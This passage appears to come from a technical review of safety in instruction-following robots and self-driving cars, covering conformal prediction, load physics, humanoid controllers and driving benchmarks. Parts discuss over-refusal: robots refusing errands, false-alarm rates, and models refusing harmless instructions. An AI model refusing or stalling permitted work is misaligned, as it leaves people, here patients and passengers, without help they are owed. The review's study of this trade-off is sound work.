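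### Deciding when to ask

When an instruction is ambiguous, a robot can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a short list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The 2023 system KnowNo applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. The language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

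To set the threshold, an engineer collects n past instructions and has people mark the correct action for each. Every instruction gets a score, which is high when the language model thought the correct action unlikely:

s = 1 − p(correct action)

The engineer then chooses a tolerable error rate ε, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one in position k, where the brackets mean rounding up:

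k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

Call that score q. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a hospital has 19 marked instructions and accepts an error rate of 10 per cent. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.25. Here are invented probabilities for the nurse's request, before and after she adds "from the gas store".

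| Candidate action | As first spoken | With "from the gas store" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the four full cylinders from the gas store | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Take the two spare cylinders from ward 3 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Take the cylinder beside bed 6 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Take the empty cylinders from the loading bay | 0.06 | 0.08 |

At first, two actions pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one she means. After she adds more words, only one passes, and the robot carries it out.

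The guarantee is:

P(the kept actions include the correct one) ≥ 1 − ε

It holds because, if the new instruction comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. If the nurse always answers questions correctly, the robot ends up with the right action at least 90 per cent of the time. The robot may do better, because she can reply "none of these" when the right action is missing.

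The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model that gave each of four actions 0.25 every time would also meet it, but the robot would keep all four and ask about every errand. The robot asks fewer questions with a better model. A stricter guarantee needs more marked instructions. If ε is 1 per cent and there are fewer than 99 of them, k is larger than n and the robot has to keep every action.

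The assumption that old and new instructions come from the same source (statisticians call it exchangeability) is easy to break. Instructions collected by day may not represent those given at night, and a new group of nurses may use different words. Updating the language model also invalidates the old scores, so the engineer has to recompute them.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all instructions. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 instructions are routine and the robot keeps the correct action for 94 per cent of them. It could keep the correct action for only 54 per cent of the other 100, which concern cylinders near patients, and still reach 90 per cent overall. The engineer can set a separate threshold for instructions about patients if there are enough marked examples.

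If an errand involves five decisions, each with a 90 per cent guarantee, the guarantee for the whole errand could be as low as 50 per cent. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating on whole errands, using the highest score among each errand's steps as its score.

A VLA that outputs only motor commands has no list of candidate actions to filter. Chen and colleagues found a possible substitute in π0.5's internal signals. For 45 trials in which the robot did a known task other than the one it was given, they compared the model's internal state with the states that ten known instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot went on to do. An engineer might use this to catch a wrong choice before the arm moves. However, all 45 trials were failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a check would raise a false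 alarm.

### Harmless words with a dangerous reading

Conformal prediction doesn't protect the patient at bed 6, because it treats the action the nurse intended as correct, and that action may be harmful without her knowing it. Screening the instruction for dangerous wording won't catch the problem either, because the wording is the same whether or not the cylinder is in use.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoid robots in a care home in 2036. Beneath the opening picture is the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty". A filter for dangerous requests wouldn't flag it, but "toasty" leaves the robot to choose a temperature. A bath at 40°C is comfortable, whereas water at 60°C can cause a serious burn within seconds. The robot should treat "toasty" as a preference within a safe range and measure the water before anyone gets in. Asking the resident to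 approve the temperature isn't enough, because some illnesses dull the sense of heat. Similarly, "quickest" should affect the robot's choice among safe routes and speeds without raising the speed limit.

The LIBERO tests can't show whether a robot would handle such requests safely. They count a trial as successful only when the robot completes the task, so a robot that rightly stayed still would fail. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of cars that take passengers' instructions, does count a safe response to an unsafe or impossible request as part of following instructions. It also runs each scene twice with different instructions, so a car that ignores them can't pass both times.

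A hospital could adapt the idea by testing the robot in pairs of runs, with the same instruction but one fact in the scene changed. In one run, the tube from the cylinder leads to a patient's mask, and in the other it hangs loose. The robot passes the pair only if it takes the cylinder when the tube is loose and leaves it when the tube is connected to the mask. A robot that always obeys gets half the runs right, and so does one that always refuses, but neither passes any pair. A policy that repeats familiar motions, as π0.5 often did, would probably take the cylinder both times.

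### Asking and refusing too often

A robot could avoid every harmful errand by refusing all errands, but it would also leave ward 4 without oxygen. A delay can hurt a patient just as a wrong delivery can, so the engineer has to count unnecessary questions and refusals as errors too.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If an answer takes one minute of the nurse's time and a wrong errand wastes ten, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. If a mistake would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, it should ask when the chance is above 0.1 per cent. KnowNo's rule doesn't take this difference into account. In the example, the robot goes to the gas store once that action has a probability of 0.85. If the probabilities are accurate, it has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, which justifies a one-minute question even if a mistake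 would waste only ten minutes.

False alarms are a particular problem when harmful instructions are rare. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 instructions are harmful, and a check catches 19 of them but also stops 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will stop the robot 518 times, and 499 of those stops will be mistakes. If only about one stop in 27 is justified, staff will probably learn to override them all. If the check stopped only 0.1 per cent of harmless instructions, it would stop the robot about 29 times, and 19 of those stops would be justified.

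How often the check runs also matters. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99 per cent reliability would make 100 mistakes. A check with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would interrupt the robot 100 times a day if it ran before every movement, but only once if it ran before each of 100 errands. Some dangers appear only during a movement, so the robot will still need a way to block movements at run time. But the robot can settle which cylinders the nurse means, and whether anyone is using them, before it leaves the gas store.

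## Carrying and lifting loads

Once the robot has collected the right cylinders, their weight changes how it has to drive. Suppose the robot has a mass of 80 kg, travels at 1.5 metres a second and can brake with a force of 200 newtons. Its stopping distance is:

d = mv² / (2F)

Here m is the total mass, v is the speed and F is the braking force. The empty robot stops in 0.45 metres, but with 120 kg of cylinders aboard it needs 1.13 metres. If someone steps out 0.8 metres ahead, the empty robot stops in time but the loaded one hits them. A reaction time of 0.15 seconds adds 0.225 metres to both distances. To brake within 0.45 metres when fully loaded, the robot has to slow to 0.95 metres a second, so it needs a measure of its load before it sets a speed.

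### Stopping and tipping

The formula assumes that the brakes limit how quickly the robot can slow down. On a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the wheels slide before the brakes reach full force. Friction is proportional to the weight on the wheels, so the empty and loaded robots both need about 1.15 metres to stop. If the robot tows the cylinders on a trolley without brakes, only the robot's own weight presses on the braking wheels, and the stopping distance rises to 2.9 metres.

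Slopes also affect a loaded robot more than an empty one. On a dry ramp that drops 1 metre in 20, gravity pulls the loaded robot downhill with about 98 newtons, which cancels nearly half its braking force. Its stopping distance doubles to 2.2 metres, while the empty robot's rises only to 0.56 metres.

Braking can also knock the load over. A loose upright object starts to tip when the robot's deceleration exceeds:

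a = gb / h

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the object's centre of mass, and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge the object would tip over. A cylinder with a radius of 5 cm and a centre of mass 35 cm up starts to tip when the robot slows at 1.4 metres per second squared. At full braking with 120 kg aboard, the robot slows at only 1.0 metres per second squared, so its cylinders stay upright. With a single 3.9 kg cylinder aboard, it slows at 2.4, and the cylinder starts to tip. A heavy load therefore makes a collision more likely, but a light one is more likely to fall over in an emergency stop.

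A rack holds the cylinders in place, but the robot can still tip over with them. Suppose the empty robot's centre of mass is 30 cm above the floor, the cylinders' is at 90 cm, and the wheels are 50 cm apart. Loading the robot raises the combined centre of mass to 66 cm and lowers the sideways acceleration at which it tips from 8.2 to 3.7 metres per second squared. Taking a turn with a radius of half a metre at 1.5 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, so if the floor has enough grip, the loaded robot tips over on a turn that the empty robot can make.

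### Slipping and overloaded joints

When the robot lifts a cylinder between two fingers, friction has to carry the weight. If each finger presses with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, the cylinder stays in the grip as long as:

2μN ≥ m(g + a)

Here m is the cylinder's mass and a is its upward acceleration. With μ = 0.4, each finger must press with about 48 newtons to hold a 3.9 kg cylinder still, and about 152 newtons to hold a 12.4 kg one. A jerky lift that accelerates the heavy cylinder upwards at 2 metres per second squared raises the required force to 183 newtons. If a robot presses with 60 newtons per finger for both cylinders, it will lift the light one, but the heavy one will slip.

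A strong grip doesn't help if the arm can't support the weight. Holding 12.4 kg at a reach of 60 cm puts 73 newton metres of torque on the shoulder, on top of the torque from the arm's own weight. At 30 cm, the load adds 36 newton metres. The easiest way to lift more is therefore to keep the load close.

*Hierarchical Admittance-Impedance Control for Mobile Manipulator Load Transfer* (Xu, Sandakalum and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an arm on a mobile base that supports a suitcase while a person guides it by hand. When the arm nears a set limit, the base takes over part of the movement. The base also turns to keep the load in front. During 28 seconds of guided carrying, the arm's reach stayed between 57 and 65 cm and the suitcase stayed within 20 degrees of straight ahead. The suitcase weighed 3.3 kg (about 32 newtons), and the person pushed with 7.4 newtons on average and 20 at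 most. This was one demonstration with one load, but the principle should suit heavier ones.

### Do VLAs take weight into account?

A VLA could adjust its speed, grip and reach to an object's weight if its network represented that weight and used it to guide movement. Xu tested these two conditions separately.

To test whether the information was present, he recorded the internal signals of seven VLAs as they processed images of everyday objects with instructions to pick them up. He then fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that tries to read a property from those signals. For two objects i and j with signals xᵢ and xⱼ, the probe computes:

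w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

The probe predicts that object i is heavier if the result is positive. It learns the weights w and the constant b from one set of objects and is tested on others. Using the signals for the object's name, it picked the heavier object about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better at picking the more expensive object (80 per cent) and the one more associated with making a sound (81 per cent).

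Xu also ranks mass below category and material, but those comparisons are less fair. The category probe has several possible labels, so its chance level is lower, which leaves more room to improve on guessing. Price and sound are better comparisons because they use the same pairwise test as mass.

Training on robot data did not clearly help. Compared with the vision-language models the VLAs were built from, probe accuracy for mass fell by 8 percentage points in the signals for the object's name and rose by 8 in those for the main camera image. The probes are also limited by their labels, which the language model GPT-4.1 supplied by comparing objects by name. Because the labels describe what a typical mug weighs, a VLA could score perfectly and still have no information about whether a particular cylinder weighs 3.9 or 12.4 kg.

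Xu used the 23 tasks with heavier objects, mentioned earlier, to test whether six of these VLAs use such information. He made LIBERO containers 8 to 25 times heavier. In 13 tasks the containers were closed, so only the instruction could reveal the change. In the other ten, the instruction stayed the same and the image showed coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl.

Success rates fell for every model in both groups. With closed containers, SmolVLA dropped from 71 to 12 per cent and OpenVLA from 81 to 49 per cent. With open ones, π0.5 dropped from 90 to 77 per cent and π0-FAST from 93 to 74 per cent. These drops alone don't show that the extra weight was the cause. As a control for the closed containers, Xu also reworded the object's name without changing its mass. The table shows the four versions of the milk task, with the change in SmolVLA's lifting speed averaged over all the closed-container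 tasks.

| Words for the object | Mass of the milk | SmolVLA's lift compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| "the milk" | 31.7 g | |
| "the carton of milk" | 31.7 g | 6.9 mm per step slower |
| "the empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g | 9.3 mm per step slower |
| "the full carton of milk" | 308.9 g | 9.2 mm per step slower |

SmolVLA lifted the full containers more slowly, but it slowed down just as much when the instruction called them empty. Without this control, an engineer could have mistaken the slower lifting for an understanding of weight.

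The success rates show the same pattern. Every model scored at most 8 points lower on the full version than on the empty one. The wording therefore accounts for at least 51 of the 59 points that SmolVLA lost, and at least 24 of OpenVLA's 32. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original scores in every version.

To compare the lifts themselves, Xu measured how much the ten commands after each grasp differed between two versions of a task, then divided this by how much they differed between repeated runs of the same version. A ratio of 1 means that the new version changed the lift no more than chance did, and most ratios were close to 1. With open containers, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA reached 1.33 and 1.15, but they lifted the full containers faster, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly.

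The open-container tasks had no control in which the mug looked full but kept its original weight, so their results don't show how much of π0.5's 13-point loss came from the weight and how much from the unfamiliar sight of coffee.

The models also had little need to learn about weight in LIBERO. Its simulator assigns every object the same density, so a bigger object is always heavier and a full carton weighs the same as an empty one. The heaviest container in the test weighed 648 grams. A strong arm can reasonably use the same motion to lift 30 or 300 grams. But neither words nor pictures made any model lift heavy objects more carefully, which is worrying for a hospital because a motion that works for a carton of milk can fail with a 12.4 kg cylinder.

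### Throwing objects that look alike

*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, in which success depends on weight. A simulated arm has to pick up an object and throw it into a container beyond the arm's reach. The simulator varies each object's mass from half to twice its normal value and also changes its friction and centre of mass, without changing how the object looks.

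The researchers trained three VLAs separately on each of nine tasks and gave each model 50 attempts per task. On average, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.9 per cent of attempts and DynamicVLA in 0.2 per cent. ForceVLA, which also receives readings from a force and torque sensor at the wrist, succeeded in 2.4 per cent. On the easiest task, with evenly weighted objects and one fixed container, GR00T succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and ForceVLA in 10 per cent.

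Vo and colleagues partly blame the low success rates on what they call physical blindness. To test this, they added each object's true mass, centre of mass and friction to the models' input in the easiest setting. According to the abstract, this roughly doubled success, but the gains listed in the text are 12.5 points for GR00T, 24 for ForceVLA and none for DynamicVLA. Adding those gains to the main results of 6 and 10 per cent would triple the scores, so the comparison may have used different conditions, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

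Most attempts failed before the throw. The arm made no useful progress towards the object in 29 per cent of failures, reached a position from which it couldn't grasp the object in 22 per cent, and failed to secure the object or dropped it in 38.5 per cent. Only about 11 per cent of failures were bad throws. About 21 per cent of all attempts reached the throw, and only roughly one throw in 18 landed in the container.

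On tasks with one fixed container, ForceVLA's average rose from 3.3 per cent with full scene variety to 35.3 per cent with none. The experiment reduced variation in lighting, positions and physical properties together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The evidence from real robots is clearer. Vo and colleagues printed three cubes that looked identical. One had evenly distributed mass, another had a metal insert near a corner, and the third was hollow to make it light. They put slippery tape on the gripper's fingers when the robot threw the hollow cube. They trained each model on 300 demonstrations per cube, then had the robot throw each cube 50 times with each model.

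| Cube | GR00T N1.7 | DynamicVLA | ForceVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly weighted | 16% | 0% | 58% |
| Metal insert near a corner | 12% | 0% | 56% |
| Hollow, with slippery fingers | 4% | 0% | 40% |

ForceVLA's advantage over GR00T fits the idea that a robot needs to sense the load it is holding. But the two models differ in more than the sensor, so running ForceVLA with its sensor disconnected would have been a better test. Even with the sensor, ForceVLA missed with the hollow cube in more than half of its attempts.

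A hospital robot carrying an oxygen cylinder can feel it slip, stop and put it down, whereas a robot that throws an object can't correct the object's speed or direction after release. If air resistance is negligible, the object's mass affects a throw only by making the arm lag behind its commands before release, and a slow lift tolerates far more lag. The PhyDEX scores therefore overstate how badly a VLA would do at carrying. They also omit much of what makes carrying hard, such as holding a load for several minutes or taking it through doors.

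The failed grasps are more relevant to the hospital than the finer physics. Reaching for an object and holding it securely are routine tasks, and the models failed at them in most attempts when camera angles, lighting and positions varied. A hospital buying a VLA to move cylinders should investigate these failures first.

### Controllers that cope with unknown loads

Outside the VLA literature, engineers have built robots that carry much heavier loads without being given the weights. In *HEFT* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 65 kg humanoid walked and squatted with a 12 kg kettlebell in each hand, and also carried a 10 kg water bottle on one side. A person wearing virtual-reality equipment supplied the movements, and the controller turned them into motions that kept the robot upright.

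Such a controller is difficult to train because the heaviest safe load depends on the movement. A robot that can stand with 25 kg may fall over if it turns quickly with the same weight. Liu and colleagues therefore cut their training movements into five-second pieces and tested each piece in simulation. They started with 30 kg and reduced the load in 5 kg steps until a specially trained expert policy could complete the movement. That load became the maximum for that piece during training.

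In simulation, the finished controller completed 90 per cent of movements with 25 kg and 75 per cent with 30 kg. Without the limits for each piece, the figures were 80 and 62 per cent. During training, a network with access to the load produced an internal code, and a second network learned to predict that code from the robot's recent movements and commands. Only the second network runs on the real robot, and the controller never receives the load as a number.

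HEFT simulates loads as forces on the wrists, so training doesn't cover a cylinder that slides in the hand. The kettlebells were also easy to balance because one hung on each side. Holding the same 24 kg at 40 cm in front of the body would move the combined centre of mass forward by about 11 cm, unless the robot leaned back.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots*, correct for such shifts as they happen. Their controller computes the capture point, which is roughly where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest:

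ξ = x + v / √(g/z)

Here x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its horizontal velocity and z is its height. Suppose the centre of mass is 90 cm up, 5 cm ahead of the middle of the feet and moving forward at 0.3 metres a second. The capture point is then 14 cm ahead of the middle of the feet. If the toes are only 12 cm ahead, the robot is about to fall unless it steps or slows its upper body.

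The controller compares the capture point with the middle of the area under the feet and applies a correcting torque through the legs rather than the arms, so as not to disturb the grip. It doesn't estimate the load's mass, because any load that pulls the robot forward shifts the capture point. The robot lifted 7 and 10 kg, and walked for 15 seconds with the 7 kg load. These were individual runs, so they don't establish a success rate. In simulation, a robot with a standard controller tipped forward and collapsed under a heavy load. That controller also lacked the new system's posture planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the balance correction contributed.

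*HLO-AMP* (Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of what happens near a robot's limits. The researchers trained a compact humanoid, the Unitree G1, to pick up boxes, carry them and put them down. The simulator included boxes of 0.5 to 8 kg from the start of training. To show why including them mattered, the researchers also tested two controllers trained without boxes, one of which trained with random forces on the hands instead.

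| Training of the lower controller | Success, under 4 kg | Success, 4 kg or more | Dropped the box at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a box | 65.7% | 19.7% | 42.9% |
| Random forces on the hands | 88.4% | 55.1% | 78.0% |
| With the box | 85.8% | 70.5% | 26.8% |

These results are from simulation, where both the robot and the box were regularly pushed. A trial counted as a success if the box ended up within 50 cm of its target within 20 seconds, even if the robot had dropped it on the way. Picking up a dropped load and trying again is good behaviour with a box of towels, but dropping an oxygen cylinder at all is a failure, so a hospital should look at the last column first.

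The real robot succeeded in all three attempts at every condition until the load reached 7 kg. At 7 kg, it succeeded in two out of three attempts, after several tries at lifting and a few drops. It lifted the 8 kg box but kept dropping it, and never completed the task. Those runs ended when the robot overheated and shut down, or when the researchers stopped it first.

During one 7 kg run, three joints exceeded their rated torque. The waist reached 58.1 newton metres, 116 per cent of its 50 newton metre limit. The right ankle reached 114 per cent and the left elbow 107. Heating in an electric motor rises roughly with the square of the torque, so the waist motor was producing about 35 per cent more heat than it would at its limit. A motor can withstand this briefly, so a successful lift doesn't prove that a robot can carry the same load along a corridor.

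For the oxygen errand, whether the G1 can carry a "size D" cylinder depends on which of the term's two meanings applies. The G1 could probably manage the weight of a 3.9 kg cylinder, but not 12.4 kg. HEFT's larger robot has carried 24 kg. None of the three controllers comes close to carrying BOC's largest cylinder, which weighs 68.6 kg. In the HLO-AMP simulations, success fell by a quarter or more when the boxes differed from the training sizes by 30 per cent, and a round steel cylinder differs from those boxes much more.

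### What the instruction layer needs to know

None of those three controllers reads instructions. HEFT's robot follows a person's movements, Nguyen and colleagues' robot takes joystick commands or planned postures, and HLO-AMP receives the coordinates of a target. Several groups have now put a model that reads instructions on top of such a controller, and how the two layers are connected determines whether the load can affect the plan.

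In *HOIST* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA) guides a humanoid that pushes a load hanging from a hoist. In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model operates a humanoid's whole body. *Opt2VLA* (2026) adds forces to the commands.

| System | What the upper layer commands | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| HOIST | Positions of the hands and head, walking, body height | Images, depth, joint and body motion |
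| HITCH | Pelvis, torso, hands, walking and gaze | Images and the 3D positions of chosen points |
| Opt2VLA | Motion goals and contact forces | Images, joint positions and joint torques |

HOIST shows how well a robot can do without direct information about the load. Placing the load accurately is difficult because it keeps swinging after the robot stops. After 50 demonstrations, the real robot left the load 9.3 cm from the target on average. Practice with rewards for accurate placement reduced this to 6.4 cm, but the error in the load's angle doubled from 14.5 to 28.9 degrees. The 19.9 cm improvement in the abstract matches the best intermediate result in simulation, where the error had risen again by the end of training. A robot can learn how one load behaves through practice, but a different load may need different pushes, and HOIST has no force sensor that would let the VLA detect the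 difference.

HITCH's commands specify where the body should go but not how much force to use. This works well when objects are light enough for the lower controller to handle unaided. The system completed 95 per cent of trials on one benchmark after training on five examples per task. But a command to put the hands at chest height is the same for an empty box and a full one, so the upper layer can't command a firmer grip. Opt2VLA addresses this by predicting how hard the robot should push. It also receives the joint torques, which contain evidence about the load.

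Most of the information still missing needs to pass from the lower control layers to the higher ones. When the G1's waist reached 116 per cent of its limit, HLO-AMP's upper policy had no input for torque or temperature, so it could only keep attempting the task. HEFT identifies the heaviest load that its expert could handle in each five-second piece of motion, but the robot doesn't use those limits after training. A higher layer that received such limits could plan a slower turn, call a porter or decline the job. SplitAdapter, the box-carrying system, already estimates mass as it walks, which is one of the numbers this layer would need.

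The way a model receives the load's weight also matters. Adding "the load weighs 12.4 kg" to a VLA's instruction is risky, because SmolVLA's performance collapsed when the words "carton of" were added to its instruction. Vo and colleagues gave their three models the physical values as numbers, which helped two of them.

Some decisions still belong to the upper layer because they depend on what the nurse wants. Suppose ward 4 is 150 metres away and the robot must always be able to stop within 0.45 metres. Carrying all 120 kg, it can travel at 0.95 metres a second and arrives in 158 seconds. Carrying one 12.4 kg cylinder, it can travel at 1.4 metres a second and arrives in 107 seconds, but going back for the rest brings the whole delivery to about six minutes. Taking one cylinder first is quickest if a patient is about to run out, while taking them all at once is quickest if the ward is only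 restocking. To choose, the robot needs information about both the patient's situation and how the load limits its speed.

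## Driving and moving among traffic

Those delivery times assume an empty corridor. When people, beds and other robots share it, the robot has to predict what they will do, which depends partly on what the robot does. The best evidence on this problem comes from cars, because regulators record what goes wrong with them.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, one 20 metres behind the other, and the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A model that assumes the rear car will keep its speed predicts a collision after 3.7 seconds. But if the rear driver brakes equally hard one second after the front car does, both cars stop with 5 metres between them. A model that ignores reactions will treat ordinary braking as dangerous, and one that uses reaction times that are too short will miss real danger.

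Traffic rules also depend on context. Drivers may usually pass a bus stopped at the kerb, but every US state requires them to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out.

A car cannot simply stop whenever its software is unsure, because the driver behind may not have room to stop. A driver travelling at 40 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 53 metres to stop, or 80 metres if a wet road halves the braking. If the car has stopped just past a bend, the next driver may not see it until they are closer than that.

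### A destination or a command

A robotaxi passenger normally gives only a destination, and the software chooses the lanes, speeds and gaps. A passenger who says "overtake now" chooses both the manoeuvre and the moment, and may not have seen a motorcycle in the next lane. The nurse's request to take cylinders to ward 4 likewise lets the robot choose how to get there. If she walked beside it and said "go round that bed", she would be commanding a specific manoeuvre.

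Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeDriveVLA* that a car's route planner converts a destination into commands, such as "turn left" or the position of the next point on the route. In older designs, a rule-based component checks each command against traffic lights and pedestrians, but a VLA has to learn from examples when to delay or override one. This is already a practical problem, because Li Auto has put a VLA in customers' cars and NVIDIA is bringing one to a production Mercedes-Benz.

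### Changing only the instruction

*Language2Drive*, the paired driving test mentioned earlier, starts both runs from the same scene with the same random seed. One run might ask the car to turn left and the other to go straight on. Both manoeuvres are known to be feasible because a program with access to the target path completed each one.

The designers tested six models on 64 pairs in the driving simulator CARLA, using three wordings of each instruction. They also tested eight models on 30 pairs in scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of runs in the reconstructed scenes that stayed on the road without a collision.

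| Model | CARLA, single runs | CARLA, both runs of a pair | Reconstructed, single runs | Reconstructed, both runs of a pair | Reconstructed, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0 | 100 |
| SimLingo | 7.8 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 68.3 |
| LMDrive | 12.2 | 0 | | | |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.3 |
| OneVL | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
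| Alpamayo2-Super | | | 13.3 | 0 | 93.3 |
| AutoVLA | | | 1.7 | 0 | 41.7 |
| ReCogDrive | | | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

In the reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 always drove safely but never followed both instructions in a pair. In one scene, it received the maximum driving score both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, even though it failed to change lanes.

In CARLA, 93.2 per cent of successful runs had no matching success with the opposite instruction. This does not prove that the models ignore language, because only 118 of the 2,304 runs succeeded. A car that responded to instructions but completed each manoeuvre only 8 per cent of the time would leave about 92 per cent of its successes unmatched by chance. SimLingo also met looser criteria for both instructions in 36 per cent of pairs, so some failures under the strict criteria may be unfinished manoeuvres.

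A separate test on recorded drives gives better evidence that the instructions have little effect on the models' plans. For 441 pairs of instructions, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average. The paths that four models planned differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, less than a tenth as much.

The results for longer instructions are also discouraging for the oxygen errand, which requires the robot to visit the gas store before ward 4. In 504 runs, no model completed an instruction that involved visiting places in order, switching to a fallback, or returning to a place it had to remember. In six further scenes where obeying the passenger would have been unsafe or impossible, the six models together correctly refused only three times. In the 24 trials that called for a fallback or a safer alternative, no model carried one out.

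### Whether a passenger's words improve the plan

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) tested OpenEMMA, a planner built on a vision-language model, on 849 scenes from doScenes, a dataset of recorded real drives. For each scene, annotators had written the instruction they would have given a taxi driver to produce the motion they saw. The researchers ran the planner with and without these instructions and measured the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took.

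According to the abstract, instructions cut the average error by 98.7 per cent. Nearly all of that reduction came from about twenty scenes in which the planner produced absurd paths when it had no instruction. Without instructions, its average error over all scenes was 6,201 metres, which implies that those twenty or so plans were wrong by about 250 kilometres each. In many of these scenes the car needed to stay still, and an instruction to wait helped.

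Without the outliers, the average error was 2.88 metres with no instruction and 2.93 metres with one, so instructions made the plans slightly worse on average. The abstract's other figure, an improvement of up to 5.1 per cent, uses only the best-scoring instruction for each scene. This comparison unfairly favours instructions, because the best of several noisy attempts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the words have no effect. The annotators had also seen what the driver did, so an instruction to stop at the kerb revealed part of the answer.

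The wording of the instructions seemed to matter. Instructions of four words or fewer raised the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while instructions that mentioned only moving objects, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.83 to 2.76 metres. These tests compare plans with a recording, so they don't show how other drivers would have responded.

### Predicting what obedience would lead to

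Xie and colleagues' own system, SafeDriveVLA, chooses one of three modes before it moves. It can carry out the instruction at once, follow it cautiously while giving way, or override it. To help with that choice, a world model predicts what would happen if the car did exactly as told:

1. The software reduces the instruction to one of six standard manoeuvres, such as a left turn, and looks up an average 2.5-second path for it.
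2. The world model encodes the current scene from two camera frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the traffic is moving.
3. It predicts the encoded scene along the average path.
4. The VLA receives this forecast with the camera image and the instruction, then outputs a mode and the car's movements.

The researchers tested it in simulation on 150 routes, giving an unsafe instruction just as a dangerous event began. On separate routes without traffic, they measured how many safe instructions it followed. They also removed its two additions to see what each contributed.

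| System | Safe instructions followed | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo in its safety setting | 55.6% | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or forecast | 55.1% | 46 | 47 |
| With modes | 59.8% | 40 | 10 |
| With modes and forecast | 83.0% | 38 | 9 |

The abstract reports that collisions fell from 60 to 38, but the basic network accounted for 14 of the 22 avoided collisions, before the researchers added either idea. The modes prevented most of the traffic violations. The forecast barely changed the number of collisions, but it let the car follow many more safe instructions, since a robot that can foresee the result of an instruction has less reason to refuse a harmless one. Success at lane changes rose from 15 to 64 per cent on the left and from 24 to 72 per cent on the right.

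Thirty-eight collisions on 150 routes is still about one for every four routes. The average paths also don't include the speed a passenger requested, so the world model makes the same forecast for "speed up" and "slow down". SafeDriveVLA missed requested speeds by 4.3 metres a second on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the versions of SimLingo. That would be a serious weakness in a robot told to take the quickest way.

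*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes the consequences of each action in words instead. Its system uses Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. A small language model reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and predicts how they would move over the next two seconds for each of up to five actions. Ordinary code then calculates whether the car would collide and how close it would come, and Jev chooses an action that is safe and suits the passenger's request.

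In one replay of recorded traffic, the passenger asked to move left "now" while a car in that lane was approaching at 18 metres a second. Without the forecast, Jev changed lanes at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later. With the forecast, Jev waited 1.5 seconds before moving left, which is a sensible way to interpret "now".

Qu and colleagues also compared different kinds of forecast. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials that ended in a collision.

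| What Jev received | Simulated merging | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the scene only | 26.0 | 48.2 |
| A forecast in which other drivers keep their speed | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| The learned forecast | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| A forecast from a copy of the simulator | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Almost any forecast prevented most of the collisions, and the learned forecast did no better overall than a simple one that assumed everyone keeps going. The learned forecast was more useful when the passenger asked the car to stop. The simple forecast didn't account for the following driver braking, so it predicted a danger of a rear-end collision from slowing down in 36 per cent of those decisions, compared with 9 per cent for the learned one. The car stopped for 90 of 100 requests with the simple forecast and for all 100 with the learned one.

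In eight of the 12 merging collisions that remained, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp and the forecast had shown every option as dangerous for several decisions. The two-second forecast was too short to keep the car out of that position. The system also received exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images, and nobody has tested it on a real vehicle. Each merging trial lasted at most ten seconds, and 2.4 per cent ended in a collision. That rate is far too high for a road, because a car that merged ten times a day would crash about every four days.

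In a small test, Jev's screening blocked all 23 unsafe requests, such as running a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. With only 105 safe requests tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

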